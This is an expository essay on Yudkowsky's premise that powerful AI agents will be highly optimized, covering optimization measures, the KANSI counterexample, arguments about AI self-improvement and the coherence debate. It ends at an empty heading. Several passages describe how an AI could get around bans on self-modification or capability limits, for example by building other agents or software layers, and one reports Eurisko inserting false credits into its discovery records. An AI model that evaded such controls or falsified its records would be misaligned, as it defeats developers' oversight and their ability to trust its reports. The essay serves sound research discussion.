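# "Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized": Yudkowsky's premise about advanced AI

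## What the page claims and what its terms mean

"Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized" is a premise in the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to create AI systems that would be good to run. The premise is that future systems capable enough to affect whether humanity survives will probably have gone through some strong process of improvement, which will have worked on most of what they do, either before or after they became powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, stated it in 2015, and other arguments about advanced AI rely on it.

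Yudkowsky wrote the page for Arbital, a website he had proposed around the summer of 2014, according to his collaborator in *Arbital postmortem*. The founders hoped to build a successor to Wikipedia, and they tried without success to make it a home for intuitive explanations and for online debate. In *What's up with Arbital?*, the team admitted that work on the mathematics explanations had stalled because too few people would spend the time to write good ones. The project ended in 2017, leaving about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky, mostly on alignment. In February 2025 the staff of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, moved the public pages to their own site with MIRI's help, as they describe in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

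*Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, in the version dated 17 December 2015 and credited to Yudkowsky and alexei, is about two hundred words long. It states the claim, gives one counterexample and two conditions that would each make the claim true, and says which condition is harder to defeat. A light revision on LessWrong in November 2025, credited to Yudkowsky and Bagiński among others, uses a newer name for the counterexample but does not change the claim.

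The page only states a premise. It does not argue that an AI will deceive anyone, seize power or fail in any other particular way, and a reader could accept all of it and still expect advanced AI to turn out well. Other pages draw conclusions from the premise, chiefly one inferring that advanced AI will look coherent to human observers.

### Relevant, and cognitively powerful

Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* calls an agent relevant only if it can change the outcome of "the larger dilemma faced by Earth-originating intelligent life", meaning whether humanity survives and keeps its future. The positive example is an AI that works out how to design proteins, uses them to build nanotechnology, and shuts down competing AI projects, all in a way its programmers can know to be safe enough to authorize. Relevance depends on what people allow an agent to do as well as on what it can do, so an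 AI permitted only to settle the Riemann Hypothesis is not relevant, however brilliant, unless the answer somehow changes that outcome. Nor is a machine that outputs only verified proofs, until someone can name a theorem whose truth would change it.

"Cognitively powerful" means able to solve hard problems across important domains. Arbital sets no sharp threshold, but its page *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that might each be enough to matter, including learning domains that nobody built in, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and devising real-world strategies that nobody foresaw. The vagueness is deliberate because, according to the page, it hardly matters whether a philosopher would call a program intelligent if the program is building a sphere around the sun to collect its energy.

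The definition of "powerful" refers only to what an agent can do, not to how it gained the ability. This makes the premise a prediction that could be false. If "powerful" already meant "the product of heavy optimization", the premise would be true by definition.

### Optimization, in bits

Yudkowsky had been writing about optimization for years by then. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure it. Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by preference. Count those at least as good as the outcome actually reached, and divide by the total. The smaller that share, the harder the outcome would have been to hit by luck. The base-two logarithm, with its sign reversed, puts the result in bits:

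optimization in bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a delivery robot has 1,024 possible routes, prefers shorter ones, and takes the fourth shortest. Four routes are at least as good as the one it took (that route and the three shorter ones). That is 4/1,024 of the routes, or 1/256, so the robot has exerted 8 bits of optimization. A random choice would do as well about once in 256 tries. The shortest route would have scored 10 bits, the maximum possible with these routes. An optimizer that exerts 20 bits can achieve an outcome in about the best millionth of the possibilities.

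An agent can be "highly optimized" in the premise's sense without being the best possible. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a working car, so the Corolla is optimized, even though some other arrangement would be faster or safer.

The measure has known weaknesses, some of which Yudkowsky raised himself. It needs a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them, and for most real problems nobody can supply both exactly. In a follow-up that October, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he presented it as a standard to reason with, not a figure people could usually calculate. The later post *How to measure optimisation power* argues that even the phrase "a million random tries" lacks a precise meaning. The measure also leaves out the resources used. A search through every route would score the full 10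 bits, which is why Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization.

This measure also differs from the premise because the 2008 posts are mostly about the optimization an agent exerts on the world, while the premise is about the optimization that something has exerted on the agent. This is usually called optimization pressure, meaning any process that keeps what scores better and removes what scores worse. Examples are evolution, training, engineering and an agent's revision of itself. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted in a comment to having thought sloppily for years about a closely related difference, between the power that observers see in a mind's effects and the effort that goes into a search.

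The two are connected. Yudkowsky wrote in the same post that "highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them." A powerful AI is such an event, since almost no random arrangement of computer code would solve hard problems in many fields, so some optimization process must have produced it. But this conclusion is nearly trivial and would not support the inferences that people draw from the premise. Those inferences require the optimization pressure to be "strong" and "general".

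### What "strong" and "general" add

The page defines neither adjective, so their meaning has to be inferred from how they are used in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which calls for pressure strong and general enough to remove dominated behavior reliably. Behavior is dominated when it leaves an agent worse off, by the agent's own standards, than something else it could have done, with nothing gained in return. For example, an AI's behavior is dominated if it buys the same dataset twice and has no use for the second copy.

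The pressure is stronger the more dependably it removes such losses, including small ones, and more general the more kinds of behavior it affects. If engineers run a chess program through a billion games and keep only the versions that win more often, the pressure on its moves is very strong, but it is not general because the process affects only moves. If a chess club then extended the program to handle its accounts, that selection would not have removed a habit of paying for the same chairs twice.

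The pressure need not be toward rationality as such. Arbital's examples include an agent that notices it is wasting money, programmers who don't want their AI to waste money, a learning process that reinforces whatever earns more reward, and a fitness test that favors whatever does better. Each would tend to remove the double payment simply because it is a loss. Arbital also concedes that some kind of pressure might be enough to produce a very capable agent and yet be sure to miss one particular kind of mistake. Such an agent could keep the mistake unless it later removed it itself.

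Yudkowsky set no threshold for how strong or how general the optimization must be. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* guessed that "general" might mean "along many/all axes" and noticed that this leaves open which axes count, but did not find that especially worrying. The ambiguity deserves more worry, because a low threshold for generality would let almost any capable system pass and make the premise easy to defend but weak, while one high enough to cover every sort of behavior would make it useful but much easier to doubt.

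### The logical form

Yudkowsky supports the premise with two conditions, and either is enough.

- **The already-optimized condition.** If one sets aside every agent too weak to matter, the agents that remain will mainly be ones on which a great deal of optimization has already acted, from inside or outside.
- **The self-optimizing condition.** Agents that become powerful enough to matter will afterwards optimize themselves, both heavily and generally.

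Self-improvement before an agent becomes powerful counts toward the already-optimized condition, and self-improvement afterward counts toward the self-optimizing one. If only the self-optimizing condition holds, an agent may therefore be powerful for a time before it is highly optimized.

Both conditions are also claims about what will happen in practice, not about every mind that could exist. The original wording includes "mainly" and refers to "pragmatically accessible paths" to powerful agents. This fits the view in Arbital's *Theory of (advanced) agents* that only very weak statements are likely to hold across all possible designs. A machine that doesn't fit the premise would refute it only if somebody were reasonably likely to build it.

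Because either condition is enough, the premise fails only if both fail:

P(premise) = 1 − P(already-optimized fails) × P(self-optimizing fails, given that already-optimized fails)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the already-optimized condition has a 0.5 probability of failing and, if it fails, the self-optimizing condition also has a 0.5 probability of failing. Both then fail with probability 0.25, so the premise holds with probability 0.75. An argument with two independent routes is attractive because its conclusion can be fairly likely even when each route has only an even chance of holding.

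The routes may not be independent, however, so the words "given that" in the formula matter. A team cautious enough to build a powerful AI without heavy optimization might also be more likely to stop it from improving itself. If that raised the second probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.8, the premise's probability would drop to 0.6.

Yudkowsky seems to have given the premise a probability of 75%. A commenter on *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post on a related dispute, wrote that Yudkowsky "explicitly assigns" it that figure on the Arbital page. Neither the LessWrong copies nor the older mirror of the site shows the figure, most likely because it was a vote and not part of the text. Arbital let users estimate the probability of a page's claim and see who had voted for what, and the mirror did not reproduce the site's probabilistic claims. The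 page's first sentence begins "The probability that an agent" and never reaches a main verb, which would make sense if it were the label of such a vote. There is no record of how he arrived at 75%, and the figure's match with the coin-flip illustration is not evidence that he multiplied two halves.

Another participant in that discussion would have given the premise a probability above 95%, reading it as only the nearly trivial claim that nobody will stumble on a powerful agent at random. A figure of 75% makes more sense if Yudkowsky meant something stronger and had in mind a specific way it could be false.

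### KANSI, the case in which the premise fails

That way is KANSI, short for "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent. Its builders take algorithms that people already understand, run them on an enormous amount of computing power, and get a cognitively powerful AI. Something then prevents the AI from modifying itself and from building other agents out in the world that could do the improving for it. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* pictures a system running on Google's or Amazon's computers and capable of cracking protein folding, with people continuously watching its processes and the problems it is working on. (The definition there is a shade looser, and rules out only "extensive" self-modification.)

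Known algorithms are the result of long human effort, and the participant who favored 95% objected that Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, is already highly optimized. On that reading, KANSI would confirm the premise. KANSI is a counterexample only if the premise refers to general optimization, because people have refined each algorithm for its own task but nothing has optimized the whole agent's behavior across everything it does. Whether a trained neural network could count as KANSI is a harder question, and people disagree about it.

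According to Arbital, KANSI would make whole classes of alignment problems much simpler, because people would still understand how the system works. But the system would lack any ability that self-improvement would have added. Nobody knew how much ability that would be, or whether a KANSI system could reach a decisive level of capability before its rivals, and this uncertainty was one of MIRI's reasons for not confining its research to such designs.

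To end up with KANSI, builders must prevent both conditions at once. Yudkowsky thought the self-optimizing condition was harder to prevent because doing so seems to require more corrigibility (a disposition to let developers correct the system) or more capability control (limits on what the system can do). Builders can address the already-optimized condition when they pick algorithms and buy hardware, before any powerful agent exists. They have to keep preventing the self-optimizing condition for as long as the agent runs, and by then the agent is good at solving problems.

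Good intentions are not enough for that, and Arbital illustrates this with the pocket calculator. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they did not always think about arithmetic the way they wanted to, so they built devices from the materials around them to do it. An AI with a wide gap between how it thinks and how it would prefer to think might do something similar without changing its own code. Its builders would have to watch it constantly to catch most such attempts, and they might still miss some.

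## Two ways an agent comes to be highly optimized

Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping whichever variants left more descendants. Developers produce AI models in a loosely similar way, though much faster, mostly through gradient descent. A neural network starts as billions of random numbers. A program runs it on some examples, measures the error in its outputs, works out for each number whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the error smaller, and adjusts all the numbers accordingly. After many repetitions, the network does something useful. A language model first trains on text, learning to predict the next word. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts whole tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Engineers also select among designs and datasets, more slowly, by comparing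 them and keeping the ones that give better models.

All of these processes select for a score, which may differ from what anybody wanted. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gradient descent tends to pick up whichever mechanism most easily makes behavior more useful right away. Evolution similarly gave people separate wishes for things like hot meals and sharper axes, rather than a single overriding wish for descendants, as *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* in the same supplement describes. Those wishes served reproduction well until people invented birth control. So a highly optimized agent may pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

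### Why hard tasks would broaden the pressure

The nearly trivial reading of the premise says only that some such process produced the agent. The stronger claim, that the process will affect most of what the agent does, needs an argument about what solving hard problems requires.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Long projects in the real world keep running into unforeseen problems. To finish one, an AI needs general skill at anticipating obstacles and getting around them, and a disposition to keep using that skill until it succeeds. Developers want AI that can finish such projects, so they reward success, and training strengthens both the skill and the persistence even if nobody intended the persistence. The argument does not require humanlike desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which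 changes its plans whenever the opponent interferes but never stops playing to win.

MIRI cited OpenAI's o1 as evidence from language models. This 2024 model did more long-term planning than its predecessors and was also more tenacious. One comparison between models is weak evidence, but the reasoning is plausible without it, because an AI that gave up at the first error message would not get far on a task that takes a month.

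The argument supports only pressure against giving up, which is just part of what "general" has to cover. Suppose a company trains an AI to run laboratory experiments, scores it on whether the experiments succeed, and gives it a generous budget. Training would make it more persistent. But if it also habitually ordered every chemical twice, and the budget always covered the cost, the habit would never affect the score, so training would create no pressure to remove it. Longer and more varied tasks broaden the pressure, since more kinds of behavior then affect the result, but the pressure still applies only to behavior that affects the score.

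A commenter on Yudkowsky and alexei's page doubted the already-optimized condition for a related reason. They suggested that a "Limited Genie", an AI that carries out orders within deliberate limits, might be powerful enough to matter without having gone through strong, general optimization.

### Whether today's models are the exception

A known-algorithm AI (KANSI) would be an exception to the premise. Arbital's example of one runs "correctly structured algorithms akin to deep learning", which is puzzling because deep learning works by training, and training is optimization.

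Whether a large language model is KANSI depends on which algorithm has to be "known". Developers know the learning algorithm, gradient descent. If that is enough, the model is KANSI as long as nobody lets it improve itself. But then it is not a counterexample to the premise, because training has repeatedly adjusted its parameters to improve its score. It would be both KANSI and highly optimized, which the premise page rules out.

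Alternatively, the "known algorithm" could mean whatever the finished model does when it solves a problem. Today's models are not KANSI by this standard, since no one wrote that algorithm and no one can fully read it. MIRI describes modern AI as "grown", and quotes the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton comparing the design of a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". On this reading, deep learning was a poor example and does not refute the premise.

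A reply in the comments under Arbital's KANSI page supports the emphasis on understanding. According to the reply, one can define a network undergoing gradient descent as "improving itself", but in the systems of that time this did not change the algorithm so much that people lost track of what was going on. It adds that KANSI would matter if an organization could build something big from similar parts and still follow its representations well enough to monitor its thoughts.

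This is a good account of why KANSI would be easier to align, but it does not settle whether KANSI would be highly optimized. People can understand a highly optimized system well and a barely optimized one poorly. Programmers have tuned the search procedures of chess engines for decades and understand them very well, while a network that has barely begun training is already hard to read. If researchers found a way to read every computation in a language model, that would not change how much optimization the model had gone through.

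Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who put the premise above 95% and brought up Dijkstra's algorithm, also said he did not know what "optimized" was supposed to mean. The answer to his example, that people optimized the algorithm for only one task, works less well for a language model, whose training covers nearly every subject people write about.

Even so, that training may be less general than its range of subjects suggests. Text prediction rewards a model for getting the next word right, regardless of whether its plans work. Reinforcement learning does score results, but only on tasks that people have set up and can score. Today's models have clearly been strongly optimized, which meets half of the already-optimized condition. Whether that optimization was general enough to meet the other half depends on how many kinds of behavior "general" has to include, which Yudkowsky left open.

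Deep learning also changed which condition the premise mainly relies on. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky's best guess was "seed AI", a small, clean program, written by people who understood intelligence, that would take over the hard work of improving itself. The AI would then have done most of the optimization. In 2022, Soares and Bensinger wrote in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that the big update of the previous decade was that people might fumble their way to AI that can do drastic things before it does much self-improvement. They still gave self-improvement a decent chance of mattering early. A commenter thought they were understating how central the idea had once been, since MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had intended to build a seed AI itself.

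### Why an AI might improve itself

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for something close to the self-optimizing condition in a talk in March 2008, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, may be able to change its own software or hardware. Such changes are unusually valuable because a better algorithm or a faster way of learning improves the system's performance from then on. They are also unusually risky, because a change that subtly altered the goal would make the system work against its present goal for just as long. Omohundro therefore expected these systems to study themselves in detail and make their goals explicit before changing anything.

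His argument also covers weaknesses that training may miss. Competitors in a market or in nature push an agent to fix only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that examines itself can look for all its weaknesses and fix those that are worth the effort. The laboratory AI that orders its chemicals twice might never lose the habit in training, but it could notice the waste and stop.

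Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. If developers blocked a system's access to its own code, the block would become another obstacle to the system's goal. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build other agents to do the computations it could not do, or add a layer of software on top of itself and change that. Arbital's pocket calculator is a real example of this workaround and shows how easily a ban on self-modification can be circumvented. It is weaker evidence that the resulting improvement will be large and general, since calculators improved people's arithmetic but left most of their other habits unchanged.

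Omohundro assumed a system that considers the long-run effects of its actions. An AI that only has to answer one question within the hour would gain little from learning faster next year. But self-improvement might start without any concern for the long run. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a fictional story about a text predictor that has no goals or memory but is very good at giving useful answers. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paper clips by tomorrow. The model answers with a short program that asks the model for ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. If the user ran the program, later copies might improve it in turn, though the narrator admits that it might just crash. The story illustrates that an AI can propose a self-improving system because that is a good answer to a question, even if the AI has no drive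 to improve itself.

An AI that tried to improve itself would not necessarily get far. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For an AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. One argument for a low *k* is that most search problems need exponentially more work for each equal step forward, so an amount of work *w* yields only about log(*w*) units of improvement. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.91 units. Reinvesting them gives log(1,006.91), which is still about 6.91, so the process stalls almost immediately.

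Yudkowsky leaned toward a high *k*, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The self-optimizing condition could still hold if *k* were low, because an AI could find and remove wasteful habits throughout its behavior without becoming much more intelligent.

### Self-modification and AI that designs AI

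A commenter under the KANSI page denied that self-modification differs meaningfully from AI systems doing AI design. People already build AI with powerful software tools, the commenter argued, and the tools will improve until human help adds nothing. If developers can align one generation of AI, its involvement in designing the next does not make their problem different in kind. If they cannot, they have already lost once the AI starts doing things they did not want, whether or not it rewrites itself. The distinction would matter only under an extreme view of how quickly an AI could gain power. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, argues similarly that an agent considering creating another agent has to judge how good the result would be, and that this judgment is the same whether the other agent is a new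 design or a later version of itself.

The reply was that AI-made improvements will advance faster than people's ability to control them. Its example was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, which achieved some self-improvement but left Lenat to handle every problem of control. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, recounts one such problem, in which Eurisko began inserting false credits into its record of who had discovered what. The reply predicted that AI systems that create new AI algorithms will help "not at all" with alignment.

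The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that it may be easier to test whether an AI design works than whether it is aligned, because checking alignment may require asking a person, but that help with alignment would then be harder to get and still useful. The commenter seems right about this, and "not at all" is too strong.

The objection does little to weaken the premise itself. If one AI designs a more capable successor, the successor has been heavily optimized before it becomes powerful, so it meets the already-optimized condition whether we call its designer's work self-modification or AI design. If self-modification and AI design are really the same, the boundary between the two conditions blurs, but an agent on the boundary is still highly optimized.

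### Why an AI might decline

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turned the usual case for AI risk against the self-optimizing condition. People have reason to fear AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to give it their goals. An AI that could build a more capable successor would be in the same position, and so would have reason not to build one. (Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

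Salib doubts that an AI could simply copy its own goal into its successor. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal, because that is what it was doing when it was rewarded. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The developers would consider this an improvement, but the successor would compete with the original AI for metal. The original AI could not easily copy its actual values either, because they are spread across billions of parameters that no one, including the AI, can read.

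Goals drift like this in practice. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

An AI would hold back from improving itself only if it recognized the danger, so Salib looked at the six orders in which three abilities might arise: improving itself, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. He rates the danger to people as high in the three orders where the AI can align a successor before it recognizes any risk, because nothing ever makes it pause. The danger is low in the two where recognizing the risk comes first, and moderate in the remaining one, where the AI improves itself for a while and then stops. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognizing the risk, then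 self-improvement, then alignment, because an AI must be able to see the risk before it can solve either of the harder problems. If so, and if the decision were up to AI systems, AI progress would level off for a time around human ability.

One reply is that an AI could improve itself in small, checked steps. The essay from Christiano's blog noted years earlier that ten improvements of 30% each multiply to a gain of about 13.8 times (1.3¹⁰), and that an older version could watch a newer one at work before trusting it. Salib could answer that people would have the same safeguards, and that if those safeguards worked well, AI would be less dangerous in the first place.

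A stronger reply is that much self-improvement creates no successor. An AI can write itself better tools, keep better notes or drop a wasteful routine without retraining anything. Salib concedes that even faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement, although he suspects it might also change an AI's goals. His argument is therefore strongest against the most dramatic kind of self-improvement. It also implies that an AI would delay self-improvement more than refuse it, because an AI that learned how to align its successors would then have good reason to go ahead, and the self-optimizing condition sets no deadline.

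### How much AI research AI now does

Salib's argument is about what an AI would choose, but so far developers make most of the choices. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents at AI companies in late 2026 write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

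The available numbers fit that description. Huxiu's November survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of the company's proposed code changes go through with little human interaction. OpenAI's index of how well its models can contribute to AI research includes tasks such as debugging research systems and running machine learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights, so the score does not mean that AI can do 57.9% of the research.

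Inventing new methods has been harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Some systems already revise themselves. The agent AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its own software, though its underlying language model stayed the same. In the Self-Rewriting experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters over eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Huxiu's earlier survey, from September, found no public evidence that an improved system is better than its predecessor at making the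 next improvement, which is what a *k* above 1 would require.

In all these cases, people wanted the improvement and decided what counted as an improvement. When AI helps build the next model, it adds to the optimization developers already apply, so this work falls under the already-optimized condition. AIDE² and Self-Rewriting come closer to the self-optimizing condition, and a powerful agent that thoroughly revised itself on its developers' orders would meet that condition as worded. Yudkowsky thought the condition would be hard to prevent, but developers can prevent improvement they have ordered by no longer ordering it. Prevention becomes hard if an AI improves itself for its own ends, as Omohundro predicted.

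The phrase "recursive self-improvement" hides this difference. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for everything from research done almost entirely by people to research done mostly by AI, while AISI uses it for full automation with no human intervention. Under either definition, a company could run such a process with an AI that had no tendency to improve itself unasked. An AI that upgraded itself when its task did not call for it, or that carried on after its developers told it to stop, would be better evidence of that tendency.

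## How the premise is used to predict what advanced AI will be like

Yudkowsky thought that knowing an AI had been through strong, general optimization would reveal something about how its choices fit together, though not what it wants. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the companion to the page that states the premise, argues that people will be unable to predict where such an AI's beliefs or preferences will conflict.

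### From wasted money to apparent coherence

Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose, and $50 for a third back to Berkeley. It is now back where it started with $150 less, and it might make the same trip again. Since it also values money, staying in Berkeley would have been better by its own standards, so the trip is dominated. No set of scores for the three cities could produce these choices, because each city in the loop would need a higher score than the one before it.

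Conflicts are harder to spot when chance is involved. Most people would rather have a certain $1 million than a 90% chance of $5 million. But most would also rather have a 9% chance of $5 million than a 10% chance of $1 million. If *u* stands for utility and getting nothing has a utility of zero, these choices imply that:

- u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)
- 0.1 × u($1 million) < 0.09 × u($5 million), which means u($1 million) < 0.9 × u($5 million)

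They cannot both be true, so no expected utility maximizer would choose this way. Arbital shows how to charge someone with these preferences twice for nothing. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99, and a switch decides which numbers win. In position A, 90 to 99 wins $1 million. In position B, 91 to 99 wins $5 million. The switch starts at A, and the person pays a cent to move it to B. If the tens die then shows 9, A offers a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to move it back. If the tens die shows any other number, neither position wins. The person would have won the same prize on every roll by leaving the switch at A and paying nothing.

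Optimization tends to remove such losses, as it does other waste, but it can't remove every inconsistency, because perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, an AI might give a conjecture a 40% probability. If it is then asked how likely it is that the conjecture and a certain lemma are both true, it might answer 55%, because the lemma suggested a proof. The answers conflict, since two statements together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the AI never held both answers at once.

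Arbital therefore limits the prediction to conflicts that people could foresee. If a conflict is simple enough for people to predict, a much more capable agent can find it too, and if it is large enough for people to care about, it is probably wasteful enough for the agent to fix. The prediction that the agent will appear coherent also depends partly on the limits of human observers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) adds that a machine might still go in circles when avoiding them is too hard to compute, but that human observers would not be able to see those circles either.

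### Where the premise enters

All of this applies only to agents that have been through enough optimization. The premise is what extends it to the agents that matter, by predicting that they will have been:

P(appears coherent) ≥ P(highly optimized) × P(appears coherent, given highly optimized)

Yudkowsky appears to give the premise a probability of 75%. If, to pick a number for illustration, a highly optimized AI has an 80% chance of appearing coherent, then a relevant powerful AI has at least a 60% chance of doing so. The chance could be higher because an AI that is not highly optimized might also appear coherent.

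The multiplication is valid only if "highly optimized" means the same thing in both places. The laboratory AI that orders every chemical twice might count as highly optimized by a loose standard, since its training covered many tasks, but anyone who knew its habit could predict the next wasted order. The premise supports the conclusion only if "highly optimized" means shaped by optimization pressure general enough to remove habits like that one.

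### The loopholes Yudkowsky left open

Arbital lists several ways the prediction could fail. A KANSI system, or an agent that kept a mistake its training had missed, could remain visibly incoherent. So many mind designs are possible that some highly optimized ones probably do not fit the prediction. There may also be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humanity has not had time to discover.

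An inconsistency might also do no harm, in which case nothing would push the agent to spend even a little computation on removing it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) includes a result that helps to judge how harmful a given inconsistency could be. Suppose a model's current forecast differs from the average forecast it expects to make after seeing new evidence. Someone could then offer it a series of bets that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event. The most that the bettor can be sure of taking, as a share of the model's wealth, is:

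D / (1 + D)

The share is just under 1% if *D* is 0.01 and 20% if *D* is 0.25. A model that lost just under 1% of its remaining wealth in each of a hundred such series would lose about 63% in total, while a model that nobody bet against might lose nothing. Whether an inconsistency is harmless therefore depends on the agent's circumstances as well as on the inconsistency.

Arbital advises that a safe way to develop AI should not depend on advanced AI becoming coherent unless there are other safeguards, and should not fail catastrophically if a better alternative to decision theory exists. If keeping an AI incoherent helped with safety, developers might be able to do it deliberately, but it would be difficult because they would have to block both of the premise's routes.

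### Whether coherence rules anything out

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that powerful agents will look coherent to people, but argued that this says almost nothing about what they will do. Take any agent, and list what it would do after every possible history of the world. Then define a utility function for each history *h* and action *a*:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

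The agent scores 1 at every step and nothing can score higher, so it is a perfect utility maximizer. The same argument applies to a robot that only twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and even the taxi passenger, who might like travelling in that circle.

Many worries about advanced AI apply only to goal-directed systems. Unlike the twitching robot, an AI trying to cure a disease has a reason to acquire money and computers. Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but this is a fact about what people build, not a consequence of any coherence theorem.

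Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, largely sided with Shah in 2019. He distinguished preferences over states, or snapshots of the world, from preferences over whole histories. If an agent has preferences only over states, the circular taxi trip is incoherent. But many sensible aims are not about states. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and no snapshot would show whether they had succeeded. If preferences can be about histories, pursuing such aims counts as coherent, but so does every other pattern of behavior.

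Ngo also pointed out that real agents never return to quite the same state. The passenger who gets back to Berkeley is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburned. Strictly speaking, even someone with preferences only over states could therefore ride in circles without contradiction. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is admittedly a matter of judgment.

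Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, proposed a repair, which is to treat two histories as the same outcome whenever no optimization process in our world is likely to care about the difference between them. Shah's construction then fails, because no such process cares which random sequence of twitches a robot makes, so the sequences count as one outcome and no utility function over outcomes can favor just one of them. Likewise, if no relevant process cares about the sunburn in Ngo's example or about riding in circles for its own sake, the passenger's $150 is wasted after all.

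The repair works, but the argument is no longer purely mathematical. To say which behavior is incoherent, one now has to know what training tends to select for and what engineers and the agent itself tend to care about. This makes the conclusion depend even more on the premise, because the kind of optimization an agent has been through determines which differences matter.

Dai also objected to Shah's reading of Yudkowsky, which was that an agent's intelligence alone shows that it maximizes expected utility. Dai replied that Yudkowsky separates "cognitively powerful" from "highly optimized", and that Yudkowsky and alexei describe how an agent could be powerful without being highly optimized. Shah, who was not sure what "optimized" meant, became less confident in his reading but would still have bet on it at even odds, because Yudkowsky's tone suggested that such an agent was unlikely. Dai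 was right about what Yudkowsky wrote, though many people who repeat the argument do leave out the condition that the agent be highly optimized, as Shah said.

In a later post, Dai described ways that even a highly optimized agent might be visibly incoherent. It might face a situation very unlike its training. Its developers might train it to use little computing power, and fixing some mistakes would take more computing power than leaving them in place. The developers might also want the incoherence, as in a proposal to have an AI handle moral uncertainty by picking a moral theory at random for each decision. Dai noted that the parts of such an AI might later agree to merge into one coherent agent, whether or not the developers approved.

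Grace (2021) gave Shah a different answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argued that coherence can make some behaviors more likely even if it permits all of them, and that it applies to an agent's behavior and actual motives together. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. An observer could invent a utility function for which this sequence is ideal. But if the assistant only wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it is paying an extra dollar a week for classes the owner can't attend, so it has a reason to change.

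Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that stops working against itself gets more done. An assistant that starts out caring about gyms and money would probably end up caring about them more consistently, rather than caring about a particular sequence of twitches. She admits nobody knows how strong this tendency is, and that it has not made humans consistent about gambles like the ones above. Still, this seems the best answer to Shah, if the AI has something like preferences to begin with.

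### Whether competent AI would be exploitable

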